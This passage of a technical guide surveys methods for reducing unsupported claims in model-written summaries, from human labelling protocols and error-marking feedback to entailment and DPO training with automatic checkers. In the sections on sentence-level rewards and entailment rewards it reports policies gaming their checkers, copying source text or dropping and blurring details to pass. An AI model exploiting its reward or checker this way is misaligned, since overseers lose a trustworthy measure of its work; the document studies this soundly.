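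More careful judges find more problems. On ordinary responses, the researchers reported three times as much inconsistency as the crowdworkers and nearly five times as many factual errors. This gap reflects differences in time, motivation and knowledge of the experiment as well as expertise, so it does not show how much a team would gain by hiring experts.

People probably need time to spot factual errors, but removing the time limit does not ensure that they will. The correct answers in QuALITY come from groups of three to five readers with no time limit, so people can answer these questions when they have time to read. But judges in an OpenAI experiment could take as long as they liked over passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, and on their own they found only 27% of the planted flaws. They were told to read only as much as they needed, so they may have read too little.

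*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested another remedy, criticism written by a language model. The researchers fine-tuned a model to point out flaws in short summaries that covered one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique corrected the setting to a video game. Judges had to list every flaw they could find. Half of them also saw eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

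To measure how many flaws the judges missed, the researchers asked other labellers to write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. These labellers later checked whether the judges had found the flaw and whether the judges' other criticisms were valid.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

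The judges became more thorough without becoming much less reliable. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They took slightly longer, mainly because they wrote more criticisms.

The benefit for factual consistency is smaller than it appears in the table. Most of the model's critiques concerned missing information, and judges found only modestly more accuracy errors with its help. They also made more invalid criticisms. If 27% of criticisms were invalid without help and 29% with it, the average number of invalid criticisms per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Judges edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

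The critiques came from a 2022 model. The newer models that Zhang and colleagues used found many errors that people had missed, but even when all five models flagged an error, more than one in five of those flags were false alarms.

Material that should help people check an answer can also mislead them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the arguments came with reasons and quotations, and judges trusted quotations that were invented. Hosking and colleagues cite a similar 2023 finding by Si and colleagues that people rely too much on a language model's explanations when these are convincing but wrong.

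These results concern evidence that the model supplies. None of the four experiments described here tested whether it helps to have judges find the supporting sentence themselves. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, as it did for judges in the debate experiments that supplied some of Wen and colleagues' training data. This check would catch invented quotations but not real ones taken out of context.

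### A labelling protocol

The following steps combine these findings. Nobody has tested them as a package, and some rest on better evidence than others.

1. Give the judges, the reward model and the policy the same complete source. Before training, count how many inputs the software cuts short. In the corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy rose well above chance only when the policy and the reward model had the full passage.

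2. Set the time allowed by the length of the source. Three minutes was too little for 5,000 tokens. If a source is too long to read, have judges check a sample of individual claims against the original text, not against a model's summary of it. The book project shows how errors otherwise pass from one level to the next.

3. Train and screen the judges, and pay them by the hour, as OpenAI did for its 2020 summarisation study. Payment per item rewards speed. Screening alone is a weak safeguard, because the judges misled in the QuALITY experiment had all passed it.

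4. Ask about consistency separately from overall quality, and use different people for the two questions. Each answer influenced the other in the work by Hosking and colleagues. If one group has to do both, it should check consistency first, so that any influence makes errors count for more.

5. Have judges mark each claim as supported or unsupported and point to the sentence that supports it. People asked for one verdict tend to pass a summary that is mostly right, as Zhang and colleagues found. A single "unsupported" label avoids making judges separate intrinsic from extrinsic errors, which Liu and colleagues' annotators found hard to tell apart. The request for a supporting sentence is a precaution against plausible wording, and its effect is unmeasured.

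6. Show model-written critiques only after the judge has made a first pass, and require the judge to check each one against the source. Critiques raised the share of planted flaws found from 27% to 45%, but over a quarter of the criticisms were invalid with or without them. The order is a precaution too, because Saunders and colleagues showed the critiques from the start.

7. Send every claim that any judge flags to a more careful reader, instead of taking a majority vote. Suppose each of four judges has a 30% chance of noticing an error, independently of the others. At least one of them will flag it 76% of the time, but three or more will do so only 8% of the time. The second reader is there to remove the false alarms.

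8. Mix summaries with known errors into the work, including some in a confident tone, and record how many the judges catch. The team can then correct the judges' error count in the same way as an automatic checker's. Repeat the test with text that resembles the current model's output, because judges who could spot an early version's errors may miss those of a later one.

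## Feedback that marks or corrects the error

A judge who finds an unsupported claim in a summary can mark the faulty words, correct them, or write down what is wrong and how to fix it. This feedback shows developers where the error is, which a comparison of two whole summaries does not. In most experiments, models trained with such feedback did somewhat better than those trained on comparisons or good examples alone. But most of the models were small, and few researchers had people count the remaining unsupported claims.

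### From an error to an edited summary

Liu and colleagues collected several of these forms in a dataset called DeFacto. They started with summaries of XSum's BBC articles by PEGASUS, a summarisation model. In one article, the BBC denied faking a wildlife scene in which snakes chase an iguana, after press reports suggested that the film-makers had joined together shots of more than one iguana. PEGASUS's summary reported the denial but placed the scene "in Planet Earth II", whereas the article mentions a programme presented by David Attenborough without naming it.

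An annotator dealt with each summary in six steps:

1. Decide whether the article supports everything in the summary. Here it did not.
2. Classify the error. The programme's name is extrinsic, because the article does not contain it.
3. Explain the verdict. The annotator wrote that the source text did not mention *Planet Earth II*.
4. Select a sentence from the article as evidence. The annotator chose the BBC's denial, which refers to the sequence but not to the series.
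5. Write an instruction from a template, such as "remove", "add" or "replace". The annotator asked for the removal of the information about *Planet Earth II*.
6. Edit the summary with as few changes as possible. The edited version simply drops "in Planet Earth II".

The scene really did come from *Planet Earth II*, so the edit removed a true statement, as the strict definition of factual consistency requires.

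DeFacto contains 2,561 annotated summaries, of which 71.1% had at least one error. Extrinsic errors appeared in 58.8% and intrinsic errors in 22.0%, including 9.6% with both. Annotators wrote an average of 1.5 instructions per faulty summary, most often to remove or replace something. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of which operation goes with which kind of error.)

Most of the summaries had only one annotator each. On the 100 summaries that three people annotated, agreement was 0.53 on whether a summary contained any error, but 0.19 on intrinsic errors alone. Annotators chose the same evidence sentence 44% of the time. Their edited summaries had far more words in common than their explanations did, partly because they all started from the same text.

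The edits improved consistency according to DAE, an automatic checker that tests relations between words in the summary. The average score was 0.62 for the BBC's reference summaries, 0.69 for PEGASUS and 0.90 for the edited versions. ROUGE fell from 48.0 to 40.3, as can happen when the reference summaries contain unsupported details.

### What instructions and explanations add

Liu and colleagues next trained models to make the edits. They fine-tuned T0pp, which has 11 billion parameters, on 701 faulty summaries and their human corrections. Some versions also received the annotator's instructions, explanation or both.

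| What the editing model received | Word overlap with the human edit | DAE score |
|---|---|---|
| No editing (PEGASUS's summary) | 76.0 | 0.704 |
| Article and summary | 77.0 | 0.835 |
| Article, summary and explanation | 81.8 | 0.899 |
| Article, summary and instructions | 88.7 | 0.904 |
| All of these | 89.2 | 0.911 |
| Human edit | 100 | 0.905 |

Without instructions or an explanation, the editor closed about two thirds of the gap in DAE between PEGASUS and the human edits. Adding either one closed nearly all the rest. When the editor had the instructions but not the article, it scored only 0.857, presumably because an instruction does not always include the correct fact. People compared 100 summaries edited with the article and instructions against the originals. They judged that 97% were more consistent and 91% followed the instructions.

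These results depend on a person having already read the article and found the error, and that person could make the edit in a few more seconds. An automatic system has to find the error itself, so Liu and colleagues trained another model, a critic, to write the instructions. People considered 39% of its instructions useful and another 31% partly useful. With the critic's instructions, the editor scored 0.859, only slightly better than with no instructions. GPT-3.5 marked 23.9% of the summaries as needing no editing, although all of them contained an error.

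Explanations also helped when T0pp had to write them along with its edits, raising its score from 0.835 to 0.867. Writing instructions along with the edits lowered the score to 0.804.

All of these models correct a finished summary. Liu and colleagues did not retrain PEGASUS, so it would keep adding programme names and other details to new summaries, and the editor would have to run on each one. To change the summariser itself, developers have to use the marks or edits to train it.

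### A reward for every sentence

One way is to train reward models on the marks. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this for question answering, with Wikipedia passages as the source (*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*). Their policy was T5-large, which has under a billion parameters, and they first fine-tuned it on 1,000 human-written answers.

Workers then read one of the model's answers to each of the remaining questions. They marked any stretch that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any that stated something the passages contradicted or did not contain. They also noted information that was missing and wrote a corrected answer. Two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore made the sentence the unit for factual errors. They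 trained three reward models:

- The factual model reads the question, the passages and the answer. It gives each sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one.
- The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons. It does not see the passages.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer one score. It learns from pairs of answers, ranked by how much of the information in the corrected answer they cover.

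PPO adds these up at each token:

reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factual + 0.3 × completeness − KL penalty

The first three terms are zero except at the token that ends the part, the sentence or the answer. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-sentence answer about boiling water at high altitude. The first sentence wrongly says that water takes longer to boil there, and gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the error. The second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there, and gets +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for being correct. An ordinary reward model would give the whole answer a single score of −0.35, which doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

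The weights also affect how much the model gains by guessing. In this scheme, a relevant sentence with one part adds 0.8 to the reward if the factual model passes it and subtracts 0.2 if the factual model flags it. Before the KL penalty, adding such a sentence raises the expected reward unless the chance of a flag is above 80%. A larger factual weight would lower that threshold, but never below 50%, because the factual model's reward for a pass is as large as its penalty for a flag. To make the model leave out doubtful claims, a team would have to penalize errors more than it rewards correct sentences. In this experiment, the average answer became only about 5% longer.

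The following scores are the shares of the test answers that the reward models passed:

| Training | Sentences with no factual error | Parts that are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1,000 answers | 74.9% | 51.3% |
| Supervised, all 3,853 answers | 75.6% | 50.8% |
| 1,000 answers, then ordinary RLHF | 78.1% | 48.2% |
| 1,000 answers, then sentence-level rewards | 81.6% | 51.3% |

The last model has an advantage here, because it was trained on the rewards that produced these scores. But workers also marked errors in 200 test answers, and they too found the fewest factual errors in its output. Ordinary RLHF came second and also greatly reduced factual errors. Workers rated the sentence-level model's answers more complete than those from ordinary RLHF in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. On overall quality, they preferred the sentence-level model's answers in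 30.5% of cases and ordinary RLHF's in 24.5%, or 61 answers against 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The reward model for ordinary RLHF, trained on 14,981 pairs, picked the answer that people preferred only 57.2% of the time, little better than chance. The factual reward model judged 77.8% of sentences correctly. Workers took about as long to compare four answers to a question as to mark up and correct one, so on this task marking errors produced a much more accurate reward model for the same labelling time. People probably find it easier to decide whether a sentence contains an error than to compare two long answers that each have several faults.

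The factual reward model often made mistakes on sentences that reworded the passages, so copying was the safer way to earn the reward. When Wu and colleagues cut the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46% longer and the share of sentences that passed rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, because the policy repeated more of the passages. The relevance model limited this copying. Without it, answers were 76% longer than with all three reward models, and much of the extra text was copied. Without the factual model, the policy answered questions more directly but invented more. Only 64.0% of its sentences passed on the development questions, compared with 73.5% before any reinforcement learning.

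### Learning from the words an editor changes

Some people correct a model's text as part of their job. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) used notes from a service that records medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors and scribes corrected the drafts before using them. For example, after a patient reported no more chest pain, the draft read "chest pain" and a user changed it to "Denies chest pain."

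A method called SALT lines up the draft with the edited version to find which words the editor kept, deleted and added. For example, if the editor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", the kept words are "patient" and "aspirin", the deleted words are "takes", "one" and "daily", and the added words are "doesn't want to take".

| Words | What the editor did | What training does to their probability |
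|---|---|---|
| patient, aspirin | Kept them | Raises it |
| doesn't, want, to, take | Added them | Raises it |
| takes, one, daily | Deleted or replaced them | Lowers it |

For the kept and added words, the loss is the usual −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word. For the deleted words it is −log(1 − p), which is large when p is close to 1. The loss for the deleted word "takes" is 0.92 if the model gave it a probability of 0.6, and 0.11 once training has reduced that probability to 0.1. Training with this second loss is called unlikelihood training. It lowers the probability of "takes" after "patient" in a summary of this conversation, but a different conversation can still make the word likely.

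Fine-tuning on the edited note alone would raise the probability of "doesn't" but would not single out "takes" as a mistake. Yao and colleagues compared this fine-tuning with SALT, using 1,279 edited passages from 70 notes. They measured how well the medical terms in new notes matched those in the edited versions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on the edits scored 61.0 and SALT scored 62.1. New notes from SALT also contained about 5% fewer of the words that editors had deleted. Training only on the drafts, without the corrections, cut those words by 17% but also cut the words that editors had added by 18%.

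After training on the edits, the model did worse at its original task of summarising a larger set of conversations. Yao and colleagues largely fixed this by mixing in old training examples and treating the reference summaries in those examples as edits of the model's own drafts. This also raised the score on the edited notes to 63.4. The method needed no new labels, although the reference summaries differed from the drafts far more than real edits did.

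An edit also gives developers a preference pair, with the edited version as the better one. Yao and colleagues tried this with DPO on GPT-2, a small model. Word overlap with the edited notes was 37.9 for DPO, 38.1 for ordinary fine-tuning on the edits and 39.4 for SALT. They suggest DPO did worse because it treats the whole draft as rejected, although most of its words also appear in the edited version. Editors had changed about 6% of the tokens on average.

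None of these measures checks the notes against the conversations. A doctor may change a draft because it is wrong or incomplete, or only to reword it, and the service did not record the reason. SALT also raises the probability of every word the editor kept. If a busy doctor overlooks an invented dose, training makes the model more likely to write it. A team using such edits should therefore have someone check a sample of the unchanged text against the source.

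### Comments in ordinary language

Free comments can describe any fault, including one that has no particular location, such as a missing event. But they come in no fixed form, so there is no simple rule for turning them into rewards. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, had a language model do the conversion, again with summaries of Reddit posts:

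1. A version of GPT-3 summarises a post.
2. An annotator describes the summary's most important shortcoming in his or her own words.
3. The model uses the comment to rewrite the summary five times, and then rates which version follows the comment best.
4. The developers fine-tune GPT-3 on the chosen version, without showing it the comment or the first summary.

The fourth step changes the summariser, so unlike the DeFacto editor, it needs no comments when it is in use.

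The rewriting is the weak point, since even the chosen versions addressed the annotator's main complaint only 57% of the time. The comments did help, as rewrites made without seeing them addressed the complaint 31% of the time. People preferred the chosen versions to the first summaries 69% of the time, compared with 59% for versions written without a comment.

After training on 5,000 examples, evaluators compared the models' summaries with ones that annotators had written from scratch:

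| GPT-3 fine-tuned on | Preferred to the human summaries |
|---|---|
| Rewritten summaries | 31.3% |
| Human summaries | 28.9% |
| The model's first summaries | 27.3% |

Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the lead of the rewritten summaries over the human ones could easily be chance. The rewritten summaries still worked as well for training, which is notable because people liked the human summaries better. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the rewritten summaries were easier for the model to imitate. They also trained a reward model on comparisons and used it to choose the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on comments. People preferred that choice to the human summary 50.8% of the time, so the two kinds of feedback worked well together.

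These are judgements of overall quality. Annotators could comment on coverage, accuracy, coherence or anything else, and the results do not separate comments about accuracy from the rest. Length may also have influenced the judgements. In a test of ways to choose among the five rewrites, people preferred the longest one to a random one 65% of the time, but preferred the language model's choice to a random one only 56% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that written comments reduce unsupported claims.

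### When a model does the editing

Doctors' edits are scarce, and privacy law makes them hard to share. In *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to imitate such edits. They gave it a patient's clinical notes and the reference discharge summary, had it make the summary worse, and used the two versions as a preference pair for DPO. GPT-4 scored Llama 2's factuality at 6.35 after supervised training and 6.65 after DPO.

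The follow-up, *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added edits in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 either damaged a good reference summary or tried to repair a poor one by GPT-2. In both cases it first listed what it would add or omit and then made the changes. These are the results with damaged references from GPT-4:

| Model | Training | GPT-4's factuality score | Preferred to the supervised version |
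|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Supervised | 3.96 | – |
| GPT-2 | DPO | 4.42 | 78% |
| GPT-2 | SALT | 4.60 | 72% |
| Llama 2 7B | Supervised | 6.48 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO | 6.71 | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | SALT | 6.82 | 74% |

The preferences come from two medical students, who reviewed 50 summaries for missing or incorrect information and could not declare a tie. If each percentage is a share of 50, Llama 2's 60% with DPO means 30 wins and 20 losses, which is weak evidence of any improvement. The 74% with SALT is stronger evidence. Gains on other measures were modest. For example, Llama 2's score for matching the medical terms in the reference rose from 35.5 to 37.5 with SALT.

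GPT-4 was better at damaging summaries than at repairing them. A doctor and two medical students compared summaries before and after GPT-4 edited them, ten that it was asked to damage and ten that it was asked to repair. They preferred the damaged version only 7% of the time, as intended, but they preferred the supposedly repaired version to GPT-2's original only 27% of the time. Llama 2 did considerably worse when trained on the repairs than with supervised training alone. Ten summaries of each kind is a very small sample, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result is a good reason to have an expert inspect a model's corrections before training on them.

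It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reducing unsupported claims, because Mishra and colleagues counted omitting important information as a hallucination. The experts judged that 72% of GPT-4's instructions to omit something had the damaging effect the researchers wanted, compared with 35% of its instructions to add something. Much of the training signal may therefore have been about missing information. A summary that leaves out a follow-up appointment may be dangerous even if the notes support everything in it.

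### When a model does the marking

A language model can also mark the errors. For *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) generated 111,897 summaries of news articles and chat conversations with four open models, and had GPT-4o mark every unsupported stretch of text. GPT-4o marked at least one in 47,678 of the summaries. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had errors in 83% of its conversation summaries, compared with 30% for Llama 3.1 8B.

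The researchers compared three ways of using the marks, each alongside ordinary training on the summaries that GPT-4o had passed:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training for the marked words, making them less likely.
- Unlikelihood training uses the −log(1 − p) loss on the marked words, as SALT does for deleted ones.
- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on good summaries and another on faulty ones. It then adds part of the first copy's parameter changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second copy's.

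The baseline trained only on the summaries that GPT-4o had passed. On conversations, the scores were as follows, with GPT-4o's consistency rating out of 5:

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B, AlignScore | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good summaries only | 4.04 | 0.868 | 4.58 | 0.900 |
| With gradient ascent | 4.09 | 0.873 | 4.64 | 0.918 |
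| With unlikelihood | 4.17 | 0.896 | 4.75 | 0.918 |
| With task vectors | 4.01 | 0.878 | 4.76 | 0.928 |

In one conversation, Pam asks Robert to collect some balloons, and he asks her to text him the address of the shop. In the baseline's summary, Robert provides the address. After unlikelihood training, the model correctly writes that he requested it.

Gradient ascent worked only when the faulty summaries had a weight of about 1%. With much larger weights, the models could no longer write coherent text. The unlikelihood loss still improved the summaries when the faulty ones had a weight of 70%. The formulas may explain the difference. With gradient ascent, cutting a word's probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 100% to 10%, so training keeps reducing probabilities that are already tiny. The unlikelihood loss is almost zero by the time the probability is 1%.

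Task vectors gave the best scores for the larger models. But as Huang and colleagues describe the method, it trains on the whole faulty summary and uses the marks only to sort summaries into good and faulty, so a yes-or-no label on each summary would have been enough. Unlikelihood training is better evidence for marking exact words, because it improved both scores for all four models.

Nobody checked how accurate GPT-4o's marks were, and GPT-4o also supplied one of the two scores in the table. The other score, AlignScore, comes from a different model and also rose, but no people rated the summaries. The study did not include DPO. It also did not measure coverage, so a model could have improved its scores partly by writing less.

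### What each form costs and when to use it

The published costs come from different tasks and years, but they give a rough idea of the effort involved.

| What people did | Time or pay per item |
|---|---|
| Marked the errors in one answer and corrected it (Wu and colleagues) | About 6 minutes, $1.65 |
| Compared four answers in pairs (Wu and colleagues) | About 6 minutes, $1.65 |
| Wrote an answer from scratch (reported by Wu and colleagues) | About 15 minutes |
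| Labelled, explained and edited one short summary (Liu and colleagues) | $1.20 to $2.00 at $12 an hour, or 6 to 10 minutes |
| Edited notes during normal work (Yao and colleagues) | No separate labelling cost |

At these rates, a thousand marked answers cost about $1,650, not counting recruitment and quality control. Recruitment can be slow. Wu and colleagues accepted 15 workers from about 70 trial submissions, and few applicants passed Liu and colleagues' test. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000, but that covered comparisons, human-written summaries and evaluations as well as comments.

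Marked sentences are the best choice for a team that already plans to use reinforcement learning on long outputs. They cost about the same as comparisons and show which sentence caused the problem. They are less useful for one-sentence summaries, where marking the sentence is the same as judging the whole summary. They also need a separate measure of coverage, since annotators can't mark information that the output leaves out.

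Edited summaries are worth paying for when the team needs good examples for the model to imitate. The most direct evidence is the hospital study by Hegselmann and colleagues, in which Llama 2 learned from corrected summaries. If users already correct the model's drafts, their edits are cheap enough to collect on a large scale, and SALT can also use the text they deleted. The money is then better spent on checking whether users notice the errors.

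Instructions and explanations take extra time and have helped mainly in models that correct finished text. A team that only wants to retrain its summariser can usually ask for just the edit. Explanations may still be worth collecting for a small sample, because they show whether annotators reject a summary for the same reason. Open-ended comments suit faults that are hard to mark, such as misleading emphasis, but crossing out an invented name or number is quicker and less ambiguous than commenting on it.

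Using a language model to mark errors makes sense when the team needs tens of thousands of marks, more than people could supply. Before training on the model's marks, the team should have people mark a few hundred of the same summaries and compare the two sets. If the model misses most overstatements, for example, a summariser trained on its marks will keep overstating.

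## Replacing human labels with automatic checks against the source

If a program can check summaries against their sources, developers can train a summariser on the program's results instead of on human preferences. In one experiment at Google, this raised the share of summaries that people judged fully supported by the source from 27% to 57%. The program passed 95% of the trained model's summaries, so it missed most of the remaining errors.

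### Why teams use checkers for this quality

Factual consistency is easier to check automatically than most other qualities of a summary, because whether a source supports a claim depends only on the two texts, not on taste or priorities. Overall human preferences also mix consistency with coverage and style, and hurried judges miss many errors. A checker scores consistency separately and can do so for every summary generated during training.

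Checkers are also easy to reuse. Stiennon and colleagues had to collect comparisons specifically for Reddit summaries, whereas Roit and colleagues used an existing entailment model that accepts any pair of texts. That model compares the summary only with the source, so a team can train on articles that have no reference summary.

Automatic checks still depend heavily on people. The entailment model was trained on ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote statements to fool earlier models. Researchers compare a checker's results with human labels before relying on it, and people have to read the trained model's summaries to see whether the summaries have really improved.

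Using a language model as the judge is not in itself a consistency check, because the model may still be judging overall quality. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compares summarisers trained on people's preferences with others trained on a language model's. In some cases, only the version trained on human preferences made up details, such as an age of 20 for a post's author. But several summaries from the other version ended with "How do I get over this?", a question that was not in the posts. When people ranked summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

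### Entailment as a reward

Roit and colleagues started with T5, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on XSum, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. After each summary, the entailment model estimated the probability that the summary followed from the article. The total reward was:

reward = (1 − α) × log(probability of entailment) − α × log(policy's probability of the summary / starting model's probability of it)

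The second term is the KL penalty, and α sets its weight. The researchers tried an α of 0.1 and an α of 0.2, which sounds like a small difference. But by the formula that Ziegler and colleagues give for the best possible policy, these weights lead to very different behaviour:

best policy's probability of a summary ∝ starting probability × (probability of entailment)^((1 − α) / α)

The exponent is 9 when α is 0.1 and 4 when it is 0.2. Suppose the entailment model gives one summary a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5. With the lighter penalty (α = 0.1), the best policy would multiply the odds of the better-supported summary over the other by 1.8^9, or about 200. With the heavier penalty (α = 0.2), it would multiply them by 1.8^4, or about 10. Actual training doesn't reach the best policy, but the results differed in the same direction.

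| Training on XSum | Entailment model's pass rate | Human raters' pass rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 |
| Supervised, on filtered examples | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 |

Three people rated each of 100 summaries from every model, and the human pass rates have margins of error of 5 to 6 points. The two versions with the entailment reward also differed in sampling temperature, which was 1 with the lighter penalty and 0.3 with the heavier one. When the researchers varied the two settings separately, a lighter penalty and a higher temperature each raised the entailment score.

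For the simpler, filtered version, the researchers removed the training examples that the same entailment model rejected, about 40% of them, and repeated the supervised training. The human pass rate rose by 4 points, which is within the margin of error. Filtering changes which summaries the summariser imitates, while reinforcement learning also penalises the summariser's own errors.

### What the entailment model missed

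The human and automatic pass rates both rose by about 30 points, so the improvement was real. The score from a question-based checker not used in training also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8. But the entailment model's pass rate was still nearly 40 points above the raters'. This is partly because raters had to fail a summary for any slight deviation from the article, whereas the entailment model passed anything it scored as more likely than not to follow.

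The entailment model also became less useful for finding the remaining errors. Before training, raters rejected about 73% of summaries and the entailment model rejected 36%, so it could have caught at most half of those the raters rejected. After training, raters still rejected 43% but the entailment model rejected only 5%, so it could have caught at most one in eight. These figures are rough because the human ratings cover only 100 summaries, but they suggest that training mostly removed the errors the entailment model could detect, and that more training against the same model would have corrected little else.

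Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had failed. In 28 of them, the error was a small addition, such as a name, number, place or job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. The entailment model had passed most of these summaries. The researchers suspect that it relied on what it had learned in training instead of the article, a weakness that Ramprasad and Wallace also found in GPT-4o-mini.

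The policy trained with the lighter penalty wrote summaries 18% shorter than the supervised ones. The researchers also tracked how summaries of the same articles changed during training with the heavier penalty, and examined 60 cases where the entailment model's result changed, usually from fail to pass. In 27 cases the policy had left out a detail, such as a time or place. In 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. In 16 it had changed the main claim.

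Raters did not mind the shorter summaries. With the lighter penalty, the share of summaries they considered concise rose from 35% to 61%, and the share they thought conveyed the important information rose from 62% to 78%. XSum is a favourable case for shortening, though, because supervised models invent much of the detail in their summaries.

When the researchers trained a 220-million-parameter version of T5 with the heavier penalty, its summaries shrank to about half the length of the references. They suggest that the KL penalty is more effective when the starting model is larger, because a larger model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability.

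The gains were smaller where the supervised model already did well. On Reddit posts, the entailment model's pass rate rose from 94.1% to 99.4%, and on news articles the model had not trained on, from 92.5% to 95.0%.

### Training on pairs with DPO

Reinforcement learning with a checker can be unstable and take a lot of compute. Ye and colleagues used checkers' scores directly as a reward and found that the summariser often lost its existing abilities unless both it and the checker were large. They instead turned the scores into preference pairs and trained the summariser with DPO, which avoids reinforcement learning.

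*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, begins with the same formula for the best possible policy. Rearranging it gives the score that would make a particular policy the best one:

score = β × log(policy's probability of the summary / starting model's probability of it) + a term that depends only on the source

Two summaries of the same source share the last term, so it cancels when they are compared. Putting the rest into the loss for training a reward model gives the DPO loss:

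loss = −log σ(β × log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − β × log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)))

Here p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the starting model, which stays fixed. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, including the starting model in the loss takes the place of a separate KL penalty. (The formula printed by Ye and colleagues omits both the starting model and the minus sign.)

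Suppose the preferred summary is "A magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck north of Lucca" and the rejected one is "A magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck central Italy". With a β of 0.5, the loss changes as follows:

| Probability of the preferred summary | Probability of the rejected summary | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | Same as at the start | 0.69 |
| 1.5 times as high | Half as high | 0.46 |
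| Half as high | One sixth as high | 0.46 |

In the second and third rows, the ratio of the preferred summary's probability to the rejected one's has tripled, so the loss is the same. But in the third row the model has become less likely to write either summary. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that this happens in practice and that the lost probability moves to outputs unlike those in the training pairs. A model could therefore learn to avoid "central Italy" and start writing something else the article does not support.

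### Pairs made without a checker

In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) created preference pairs from two ways of generating a summary. Beam search develops several likely versions in parallel and keeps the most probable one. Random sampling draws each token by chance, and a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Beam search generally gives more consistent summaries, so the researchers labelled its output as preferred and the sampled output as rejected.

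Training GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on these pairs raised the average AlignScore of its summaries of Reddit posts from 89.2 to 91.6, while training it on human preferences lowered the score to 88.1. GPT-3.5 rated the two kinds of training about equally overall, choosing the summaries produced after training on the rule-based pairs 47% to 50% of the time. The researchers also showed people 100 pairs of summaries, each with one that scored above 0.5 on AlignScore and one that scored 0.5 or lower. People chose the higher-scoring summary in 69 of the pairs.

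The sampled summaries were easy to reject, with an average AlignScore of only 25 at the temperature used for GPT-J. When Choi and colleagues replaced them with summaries from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, the trained model's AlignScore fell to 52 and its summaries had almost no words in common with the references. They attribute this to the similarity of the two summaries in each pair. In another experiment, they repeated the original training with new pairs from the improved model, and it copied more and more text from the posts.

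### Near-identical pairs and two weak checkers

Ye and colleagues kept the similar pairs and changed how they were labelled. Beam search is better on average, but when two summaries are almost the same, the one from beam search may well be the one with the error. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate two similar summaries of each source. One is the most probable summary from beam search, and the other is either the second most probable or the result of greedy decoding.
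2. Score both against the source with two inexpensive checkers, SBERTScore and SummaC.
3. Keep the pair only if both checkers give the same summary the higher score.
4. Train the summariser on the remaining pairs with DPO.

The checkers disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Discarding these pairs may make the remaining labels more accurate. If each checker picks the better summary 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, and both are right on about 94% of those. Real checkers share some weaknesses, so the true figure is probably lower.

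The method raised the average AlignScore of all four models on both datasets:

| Model | XSum, before | XSum, after | Reddit, before | Reddit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

The newer models gained much less. LLaMA and DeepSeek had not learned from XSum's flawed reference summaries, so they had less to correct. DeepSeek also writes out its reasoning before the summary. Ye and colleagues suggest the labels were less useful for DeepSeek because they reflected only the final text.

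BART's results on XSum show how much the labels matter when two summaries are alike. BART started at 61.9.

| Similarity of the pairs | Beam search always preferred | Labels from two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| 83% | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| 35% | 66.4 | 72.0 |

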